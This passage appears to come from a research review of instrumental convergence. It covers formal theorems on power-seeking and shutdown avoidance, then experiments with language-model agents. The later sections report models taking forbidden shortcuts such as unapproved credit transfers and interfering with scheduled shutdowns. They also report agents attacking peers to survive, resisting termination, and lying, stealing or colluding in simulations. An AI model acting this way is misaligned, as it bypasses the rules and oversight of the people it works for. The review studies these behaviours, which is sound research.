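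Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years. After the second century, each fund should have reached £4,061,000, to be divided between the city and its state. He planned nothing beyond that. The £100,000 would have grown to about £13 million if left at 5% for the second century, but spending it halfway ensured that each city would get something even if its fund later failed.

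The funds grew more slowly than Franklin had hoped. After a century, Boston's held about $390,000, compared with a forecast worth about $640,000, and Philadelphia's held less than a third as much as Boston's. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's was worth about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, while Franklin had forecast about $7 million for each, at the exchange rate of the day. In 1990 the managers could have argued, as Koopmans's planner would, that another century would multiply the money again. But the will set the date, and the cities and states were waiting for their shares. Franklin's chosen investment also did some good along the way, since the loans were meant to set up young tradesmen in business.

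*That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a 2017 paper by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, describes a far longer wait. Its "aestivation hypothesis", named after the summer sleep of some animals, is that advanced civilizations might be dormant, which would explain why we see no sign of them. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The universe cools as it expands, so a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible could save its energy for a colder era and carry out about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures.

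This wait would have a natural end, because the universe should stop cooling as it approaches a minimum temperature, more than a trillion years from now. Over most of that time, the temperature would halve about every 12 billion years, so the amount a unit of energy can do would grow extremely slowly. By the rule for the paperclip factory, waiting would be a mistake if the yearly risk of ruin were above roughly 1 in 17 billion.

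Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued in a 2019 comment on the paper that such a civilization would gain nothing by waiting. Erasing information produces entropy, or disorder. The figure of 10³⁰ assumes that this entropy can go only into the cosmic background radiation, and that getting rid of it takes less energy as the radiation cools. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb more directly. Each bit of entropy this matter absorbs allows one bit of information to be erased, whatever the temperature. If they are right, a civilization that slept for a trillion years could use this matter to erase no more information than if it had started at once.

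## What theorems show about agents with unknown goals

If we know that an agent wants paperclips, we can work out its best plan from the growth rate and the other inputs. Several theorems on instrumental convergence cover a harder case, in which nobody knows what the agent wants. They show that certain choices suit more of the possible goals than the alternatives do.

### How to count goals

There are infinitely many goals an agent could have, so "most goals" needs a definition. One way is to write a goal as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and let "most" mean more than half of the ways to shuffle those numbers among the outcomes. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and make clips or pins forever. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them, and running is best in four. The split is the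 same for any three different numbers, so running suits most goals in this sense.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to Markov decision processes. These are worlds with a fixed list of states, in which the agent's action at each step determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A goal gives each state a reward, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. A discount rate of 10% a step means a γ of about 0.91. An agent with γ very close to 1 cares almost entirely about where it ends up.

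Their theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions of the world, where each action is the only way into its region. Suppose region A contains a copy of region B, so that after some relabelling of states the agent can do in A everything it could do in B, and perhaps more. As Thorstad restates the result, entering A is then optimal for at least as many of the shuffled goals as entering B, whatever the discount rate.

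A larger example is a world with ten permanent end states, one of which is shutdown. The agent starts in a lobby, where it can either shut down or step into a hall that leads to the other nine end states. If we draw the rewards without favouring any state, each end state has the same chance of being the best. A perfectly far-sighted agent ignores the step it spends in the hall and heads for the end state with the highest reward, so it prefers shutdown one time in ten. With a thousand end states, it would prefer shutdown one time in a thousand.

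Impatient agents shut down more often. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is 0.5 − 0.4γ. This is 14% at a discount rate of 10% a step and 30% at a rate of 100%. It approaches one half for an agent that cares only about the next step, because that agent compares only shutdown and the hall.

### Power as average prospects

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

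POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent collects if it starts in s and acts optimally. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its starting state. The fraction in front converts the total to an amount per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

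If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such options, the power is n/(n + 1), so most of the benefit comes from the first few options. The hall with nine exits has a power of 0.9, and a hall with 99 exits would have 0.99.

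An option is also worth less if the agent can't stay in it. In one case that Turner and colleagues work through, the agent can stay in its present state or alternate between that state and a neighbouring one where it can't remain. For a very patient agent, the present state has a power of about 0.58, because even an agent that strongly prefers the neighbouring state can spend only half its time there.

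An action seeks power relative to an alternative, under this definition, if it leads on average to states with more power. Staying switched on therefore counts as seeking power relative to shutting down, much as not retiring today does relative to retiring. The agent in the hall seeks power in this sense without taking anything from anyone. It gives up that power at the next step, since every end state has a power of only 1/2. An agent that knows its world and its goal keeps its options open only until it can take the one it wants.

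Turner and colleagues don't prove that agents will accumulate wealth. Thorstad quotes their conjecture, extrapolated from their results, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. He considers a possible argument for it, that taking resources would give an agent more options and stop people from removing those it has. But disempowering people could also close off options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

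### Regions and resources

The theorem that comes closest to the claim about wealth uses a different model. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, technologies and the means to reach distant places. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible final states equally.

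A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start, but eventually returns them and produces extra. For example, making solar panels takes energy at first but recovers it later. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some best plan leaves idle, at least one best plan gathers resources in that region, because spare resources never do harm in this model.

A stronger theorem gives conditions under which *every* best plan must gather outside resources. Suppose an agent cares only about the paperclips in its factory and is indifferent to the meadow next door. It can make at most a million clips without outside resources, but it could make five million with energy from solar panels in the meadow. Every best plan therefore takes something from the meadow.

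The conclusion still holds if the agent cares a little about the meadow. If the difference between the best and worst possible meadow is worth three million clips to the agent, every best plan still takes resources from the meadow, because the energy is worth four million. If the difference is worth six million, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful for testing counterarguments, such as some writers' suggestion that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space holds far more energy than the Earth. In this model, plentiful energy elsewhere isn't enough, since the agent could take the energy in both places. It leaves a region alone only if taking the resources there would use up more than it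 gains, or if it cares enough about the region's state. It trades with the inhabitants when it would gain more by trade than by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it may care about some regions more than others. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has cells, every best plan burns all the region's cells or all but one. If the agent cares about the region, it still changes nearly everything there, leaving at most one 0.

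Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the agent as a perfect maximizer that stands outside the universe it acts on. They acknowledge that real systems must approximate, and that their model can represent the agent's death only crudely, for example by removing all its useful actions once certain regions reach certain states.

### More choices and better choices

Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed list of outcomes. This model does not require regions or a stream of rewards. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its goals are random in a weak sense. Nothing favours one outcome over another in advance, every assignment of values is possible, and the agent will almost certainly value some outcomes more than others. The power of a position is the range of lotteries it offers, where a lottery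 assigns a probability to each outcome.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same options and more. Suppose one workshop can make clips or pins, another can make clips, pins or staples, and agents care only about which product they make. The third of agents that like staples best will choose the larger workshop. The other two thirds gain nothing from the extra option, so they have no preference between the workshops. If they toss a coin, two thirds of all agents end up in the larger one.

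His strongest result covers positions that widen the agent's options in every direction. Suppose an agent in a small workshop chooses one of the three products and has a 50% chance of making it and a 25% chance of making each of the others. A large workshop raises the chance of making the chosen product to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each. Whatever an agent prefers, it does better in the large workshop, so a random agent is almost certain to choose it. An agent that values only clips would accept a risk of up to 37.5% of making nothing in order to move there.

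Survival, information and money roughly fit this pattern. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left to it is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could in principle get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, a point closely related to Good's theorem. Money fits less well, as Tarsney admits, because to fit fully it would have to help with every possible end.

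He also accepts that real options are seldom so easy to compare, because most choices rule out some outcomes while making others possible. Whether building machines rules any out depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the small factory can stamp either clips or pins, and its owner has two years. If it builds machines in the first year, it can make up to three million objects in the second, in any mixture. If it stamps a million clips in the first year, it can add only another million objects in the second. When an outcome is just the final count of clips and pins, building allows every outcome that stamping does and many more, so a random agent is more likely to build. When an outcome also includes when each object was made, building rules out having any clips in the first year, so neither plan allows every outcome the other does.

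Tarsney also has results for such cases, but they are weaker. They depend on how many possibilities a position offers rather than on which ones. In one of his examples, an agent can either choose one of two certain outcomes or take a gamble with an even chance of two others. If its value for each outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it prefers to choose with probability 17/24, or about 71%. Otherwise, it values the gamble's outcomes enough to prefer the gamble.

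No measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts random agents' choices. Tarsney proves this with a pair of positions, the shield and the lever. With ten outcomes, the shield lets the agent rule out one and gives each of the other nine a 1 in 9 chance. The lever lets the agent raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
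|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants protection from the worst one, while an agent that is happy with almost none wants help reaching the best. To predict which position an agent will choose, we need to know something about how its values are distributed. This suggests that agents may also differ in how they divide effort between guarding what they have and acquiring more.

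An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it can gain absolute power, which for Tarsney means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for any agent, and a position very close to it is almost as good. But agents would still accept very different risks to get there. If an agent currently has an equal chance of each of the ten outcomes, and failure is worth 0, the hard-to-please agent should gamble on absolute power even with a 90% chance of failure, while the easy-to-please agent should refuse if that chance is above 10%. Tarsney expects the theorems to be much less informative if future AI agents live among many others of comparable strength and none has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power.

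One agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking for it. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. But agents can't all have absolute power if their goals conflict and they won't give way.

### Biases that pull in opposite directions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but his conclusions are more cautious. He finds biases towards preserving those desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Such a bias makes a choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it. According to *The Veto Variable*, he found no bias towards survival and concluded that we should think the agent no more likely than not to promote its own survival.

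This differs from the example of the ten end states, where nine agents in ten avoid shutdown, largely because of how agents value uncertain plans. A random agent values an uncertain plan at the average of its possible results, and an average over many results is seldom very high or very low. Suppose each of the nine exits from the hall leads to a thousand equally likely outcomes instead of one definite end state. If each outcome's value is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, every exit is worth about 0.5 to nearly every agent. Shutdown, if its result is still definite, could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the agent prefers it about 49% of the time. If the result of shutdown is just as uncertain as that of the exits, the figure returns to 10%.

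In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow described these two effects as competing biases. An early choice that gives an agent more options later is favoured because it is part of more plans, but disfavoured because those plans tend to leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

The question matters for long investment phases because a plan that runs for decades usually leaves more to chance than one that ends tomorrow. An agent can reduce that uncertainty by learning, but we can't work out by how much from counting options alone.

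Gallow also complains, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that some definitions make the value of power a tautology. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then it is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his own results are elementary but still informative, because they show when an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. The reply has some merit, since the definition of power alone doesn't tell us that the agent would accept a 37.5% risk to reach the large workshop.

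*The Veto Variable* argues that an early shutdown sets back any goal that takes time. This argument avoids Gallow's doubts because it doesn't rely on drawing goals at random. However, the paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

### Dreamland and the goals an agent might have had

Thorstad tests the counting method with a variation on the shutdown problem. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but cannot leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem of Turner and colleagues, entering it suits at least as many goals as staying out. In the ten-state world, replacing shutdown with 91 dream states would give a hundred end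 states, and a far-sighted random agent would choose Dreamland 91% of the time.

Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If the conclusion is right, people can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. It may instead be wrong because any sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. In that case, the number of states doesn't determine what agents prefer, and the argument that they avoid shutdown also loses its support.

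A defender of the theorem could accept that similar states should have similar values, but argue that the world outside Dreamland varies in ways that matter more. For most goals anyone is likely to have, a world full of paperclips differs from a world full of forests far more than one sheep differs from another. That seems plausible, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

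Thorstad's other objection is that no one acts on shuffled goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, a crime comes out best, but he is still going to help her. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion of assignments that favor a crime without making him any more dangerous. The shuffled values matter only if he could easily have had them.

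Turner and colleagues' partial answer is that people may not know exactly what reward function a system will optimize. Tarsney adds that developers who try to train a default tendency out of an agent may find it hard to be very confident before deployment that they have succeeded. To treat a proportion of shuffled goals as a probability, we would still need to know how training selects goals.

Some later work tries to supply this. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli on a broad class of decision-makers whose goals can be changed by adjusting a parameter, and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramár on goals that fit an agent's training. Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to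 avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument addresses Thorstad's objection more directly because it excludes goals that training would have removed. But it still assumes that the agent has acquired some goal from the set, and it is mathematical rather than experimental.

Thorstad objects more broadly that none of this establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an agent can keep its options open in order to save whales. The dispute over shuffled goals hardly matters for the paperclip maximizer, because we already know its goal.

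### An agent that seeks its own end

A small piece of information about an agent's goals can overturn the count. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a theoretical agent called AIμ, which knows exactly how its world works and maximizes its expected future reward. They define death as the point after which the agent stops observing and acting, and prove that the agent treats death just like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever.

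Death has a value of 0 for AIμ. If rewards can't be negative, AIμ therefore avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided that some other action has a positive expected reward. If all rewards are negative, as when they lie between −1 and 0, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

A surprisingly small change can cause this. Suppose an agent can receive 0.7 or 0.2 at each step. If its designers subtract 1 from both, the rewards become −0.3 and −0.8. The agent still prefers the first reward to the second, and in most models the subtraction would not change its behaviour. But death stays at 0, so it goes from being the worst option to being the best. In the ten-state world, if shutdown is also fixed at 0, agents with positive rewards never choose it and agents with negative rewards always do. The figure of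 one in ten holds only when shutdown's value is drawn from the same distribution as all the others.

The result applies to agents that value the rewards they receive. A paperclip maximizer instead values paperclips, which exist whether or not it observes them, so it would judge its own death by how many paperclips the world would contain without it. The result is a better fit for an AI that loses a point for every day its factory misses a target. If that AI cares only about points lost while it is running, it may prefer to be switched off.

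Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might work as a safety measure, since an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became too powerful. They add that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks.

They also have a result that bears on how long an agent should wait. It concerns AIXI, a related agent that must learn how its world works. AIXI can observe only histories in which it has survived. If it keeps surviving real dangers, its estimate of the risk from its course of action falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps.

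In the century-long factory example, an agent facing a hazard rate of 5% a year should stop building in year 86. An agent that reasoned like AIXI and had survived for decades might estimate the hazard as close to zero and build until year 90. The loss would be small in that case, but much greater if the true hazard were above the growth rate, since the agent should then never have started building.

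### Duration and order

None of these theorems sets an upper or lower limit on the share of an agent's behaviour that goes to instrumental goals. The ten-state world shows why counting options can't set one. Suppose a corridor separates the lobby from the nine exits, and the agent can't turn back. The number of end states is the same however long the corridor is, so the chance that a perfectly far-sighted agent prefers shutdown remains one in ten. It would walk a million steps as readily as one, and if someone switched it off before it reached an exit, it would have spent its whole existence on the way to its goal.

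An agent that discounts the future is more likely to prefer shutdown when the corridor is longer. If the reward for every state, including those along the corridor, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's chance of preferring shutdown is 0.5 − 0.4γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps before it can enter an end state.

| Steps before the agent can settle | Chance of preferring shutdown, no discounting | Chance of preferring shutdown, 10% discount a step |
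|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 50 | 10% | 49.7% |

The theorem of Turner and colleagues holds in every row, because shutdown never suits more than half of the goals. But at 50 steps, the discounting agent has almost no advantage left from keeping options open. Only patient agents favor options that require long preparation, as we would expect from the factory's switching rule.

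The theorems also don't specify the order of the agent's activities. In the Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, suppose the agent values one region of ten 0s and is indifferent to another region of ten 0s. It could burn all ten cells in the second region and then change the ten in the first, which takes 20 steps. Or it could burn one cell and then burn and change cells at the same time, which takes 11. Both plans end with ten 1s and have the same utility, because only the final state counts. The theorem requires the agent to gather resources, but not to gather them all before it starts on its goal.

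Each plan consists of ten burnings and ten changes, so half of the agent's actions gather resources. That share depends on how much energy a change requires in the Bit Universe. If changing a cell required nine units of energy instead of one, and the agent had enough cells to burn, 90% of its actions would gather resources. The theorem guarantees only that at least one action will produce resources.

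Tarsney's results concern which of two positions an agent chooses, and he leaves the probabilities of whole sequences of choices to later research. Calculating them would require a particular distribution of goals and a particular decision tree with specified costs and delays. The turnpike theorem, which Turner and colleagues mention as related work, limits how long the best plan can stay away from the fastest-growing mixture of goods. It can do this because it assumes a specific technology for turning goods into more goods, which a count of goals or options doesn't include.

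## Experiments with simulated agents and language models

An experiment based on the small factory can show what a particular system will do, which theorems about possible goals can't. We could tell an agent to make as many paperclips as possible, give it one machine, and run it with horizons of one, two and ten years. If it reasons well, it will spend longer building machines when it has more time. We could then repeat the ten-year run, but with any machines it builds unable to make paperclips. If the agent knows this and still builds them, it must want machines for some reason other than paperclips.

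A test of delay therefore needs a final goal the experimenter knows, a time horizon the experimenter can change, and resources that are useful in one condition and useless in another. To measure dominance, it also needs a log of everything the agent did, including ordinary preparation that nobody would object to. None of the experiments below meets all these requirements, though some come close to meeting one or two.

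### Four points now or a thousand later

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an approximate version of AIμ, the fully informed agent that Martin and colleagues studied. At every step, the agent could either earn 4 points and return to the start of a path, or move along the path, which gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 points on the sixth. An agent that always followed the path therefore spent 83% of its steps on preparation.

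The world and the rewards stayed the same in every run, which lasted 200 steps. Lamont and colleagues changed the rule by which the agent discounted later rewards:

| Discounting rule | What the agent did | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 150% a step or more | Always took the 4 points | 792 |
| Constant rate of 67% a step or less | Always followed the path | 33,000 |
| Power rule, which makes the agent more patient as it ages | Took the 4 points for about 100 steps, then gradually changed over to the path | 15,412 |
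| Hyperbolic rule, at one setting | Always planned to start along the path at the next step | 792 |

A hyperbolic discounter cares much more about a one-step delay now than about the same delay later. At that setting, the agent planned at every step to take 4 points once more and then set off for the thousand points. It never set off, which is the kind of procrastination that Lattimore and Hutter's theory allows.

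The exact settings are less reliable than the general pattern. In the hyperbolic runs, the agent became patient when Lamont and colleagues raised a parameter that, in their own formula, makes an agent less patient. By that formula, the thousand points should have outweighed the small rewards at every setting they tried, by nearly ten times even at the least patient one. The agent planned by sampling possible futures and looked only ten steps ahead, so its imperfect planning may have caused some of the procrastination. For the power rule, they also changed the settings of the planning method.

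The experiment had a known goal, and the discount rate worked much like a horizon. But the agent had nothing to accumulate, because steps along the path led only to the thousand points. The experimenters also programmed the agent's patience. Their results confirm that a working program can delay for the reasons given in the theory, but we can't infer from them how patient other agents will be.

### Three causes of the same behaviour

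Nobody can set a language model's discount rate as directly as a simulated agent's, or be sure of its final goal. A model that takes extra computing power or avoids being switched off might have reasoned that doing so would help it achieve a goal. It might also just be following an instruction to finish a job, or imitating text written by people, most of whom wanted money and feared death.

Experimenters can try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If extra computing power stops being useful, a model that reasons from a goal should stop seeking it. If the experimenters make clear that an order to stop overrides the order to finish, a model that was only obeying should stop, while a paperclip maximizer would carry on if it could. If they describe the situation as a game but keep the payoffs the same, a model that imitates human text may behave differently, while a model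 that reasons from the payoffs has no obvious reason to.

The causes can also work together. For example, a model may reason carefully about how to finish a task that it is doing only because someone asked.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko describe its test as narrow and moderately realistic, and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. Only what models tend to do is relevant to whether they would pursue instrumental goals when left to choose.

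Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten more recent models seven computing jobs of the kind a remote office worker might do. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved using someone else's account or interfering with a scheduled shutdown.

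Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The reported rates give the following counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure available | 4 | 1.9% |
| As baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
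| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| As baseline, but the official procedure is blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut resemble the factory test with working and broken machines. Models took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake, like the key collector in Thorstad's example, would have taken both. The result suggests that models respond to usefulness, but it doesn't show whether they care about the job or are only following instructions.

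A review of the logs also confirmed that the model took the shortcut for the sake of the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule or limit. When the official procedure in the budget job was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

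Clearer instructions made the shortcut much less common. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models, made by Google, took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to four, as did an approved way to report the problem. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to consider either unless it expected to be caught or punished.

Those two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. The models differ so much that an average over ten of them is a poor predictor of how any one model behaves.

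The jobs were short, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't vary the horizon. The 5.1% figure is the share of runs in which the model took a particular kind of shortcut. It doesn't measure how much of each run the model spent on preparation. A model that spent nearly the whole run reading documents and then followed the official procedure would have counted as showing no instrumental behaviour.

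### Survival in a grid and on a computer

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, an earlier simulation of agents competing for resources. Agents used energy when they moved and even when they stood still. An agent gained 50 units of energy whenever it reached an energy source, and died if its own energy ran out. In most of the experiments, the prompt explained these rules but gave the agent no goal.

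In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the reported percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials.

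The experimenters then added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop shows its earlier attacks came from genuine survival instincts. But the added sentence didn't change what an agent gained by attacking, so the drop fits imitation better than reasoning from a goal. They also suggest a similar explanation, that models learned survival habits from human writing. With so few trials, some of the change could be due to chance.

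Another experiment did give the agents a goal of collecting treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route crossed poison. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also obeyed in only a third of the poison trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

The agents that refused may have put survival above the goal, but an agent that cared only about treasure might also have refused, because it could have died before reaching the treasure. The prompt warned the agents that they would die soon after stepping on poison. The three models that always obeyed scored about 6.7 on the study's measure of progress, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so their agents may often have died before reaching the treasure.

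In the grid world, reproducing used up 150 units. In runs with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after they had enough, but a minority built up much larger reserves first, which resembles an investment phase. Since these agents had no assigned goal, we can't tell whether they were saving for a particular purpose.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, used an AI judge to check seven newer models for power-seeking, which they defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. They gave the models control of a simulated Linux computer and a series of ten maintenance tasks. In half the conditions, they also warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

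The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. The threat of termination did not raise the rate, which was 2.00% without warnings and 1.00% with only the threat. When models were also warned not to cheat on the tests, the rate was 2.14% with or without the threat. Across all runs, the average rate was 0.87% for acquiring resources and 0.34% for self-preservation. The judge could detect blatant cases. In a separate check, the experimenters told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs.

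Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, mostly by doing more work. If its pass rate was below 70%, it tried to fix tasks it had failed earlier and openly gave avoiding termination as the reason. An agent whose survival depends on its output has a reason to produce early, like the paperclip machine whose owners lose patience. Azarm and colleagues count the extra work as a sign of self-preservation, although the model was doing more of its assigned work instead of delaying it.

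Power-seeking was more common in tasks that took more turns, appearing in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those finished within five. But every task had the same limit of 25 turns, so the number of turns reflects how long a model struggled, not how far ahead it planned. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have been too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and recommend tests that last days or weeks.

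Even if the measured rate of power-seeking is low, preparation could still take up most of an agent's effort, because the measure excludes preparation that the task requires. For example, a system administrator may need to spend most of the day reading logs and an hour fixing the fault. Most of that work is gathering information, but the judge should not count it as power-seeking.

The AI start-up Emergence ran a longer, 16-day simulation. According to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), the company says its agents looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed people might end the experiment. The account doesn't include how often they did this or a comparison with agents that faced no threat, so it is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

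### What simulated businesses measure

Running a business gives an agent capital to invest and a long time to profit from it. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The paper notes that running the business involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also serve harmful purposes.

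Later models have earned a lot more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year, with late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but this was in a contest between several machines whose operators could email one another, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

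These balances don't show that the models seek wealth as a means to something else, because making money is their assigned goal. Vending-Bench would be a much better test of instrumental convergence if the experimenters scored the agent by the number of cans it sells, made any leftover money worthless, and ran the business for a month in some trials and a year in others. An agent that wanted money only to sell more cans would invest early, then stop building up cash as the end approached.

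A final balance also doesn't show when an agent invested. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tracks more of the process by recording each model's cash over the 500 days it runs a simulated start-up. Research in the simulation takes days or weeks, and customers pay on regular billing dates, so the agent has to spend money well before it sees any return. But a falling cash balance could come from sensible investment or from waste, so cash alone wouldn't identify an investment phase either.

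Differences in competence also make the results harder to interpret. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models and human experts managed a simulated company's finances. Only 16% of the models' trials lasted to the end, and five of the 11 models never completed one. The human experts kept larger reserves, with a lowest cash balance of $14.3 million compared with $9.6 million for the models, and used far fewer tools, 0.2 a month compared with 2.2.

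The people in that experiment took more care to keep the company in business than the models did. GPT-5.4, for example, remained passive until its cash ran out. That doesn't show that it placed no value on survival, because it may have failed to detect the danger or to find a way to avoid it. An agent that does little to gain or protect resources may be planning poorly rather than lacking interest in them.

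The game in *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) is probably the closest of these simulations to the paperclip factory. It is based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*, in which players trade resources, use them to produce others, and bid for colonies and technologies. The game ends at a fixed time, and only the value of a player's holdings at that point counts. A strong player buys productive assets early, lets their output compound, and turns the proceeds into points late in the game.

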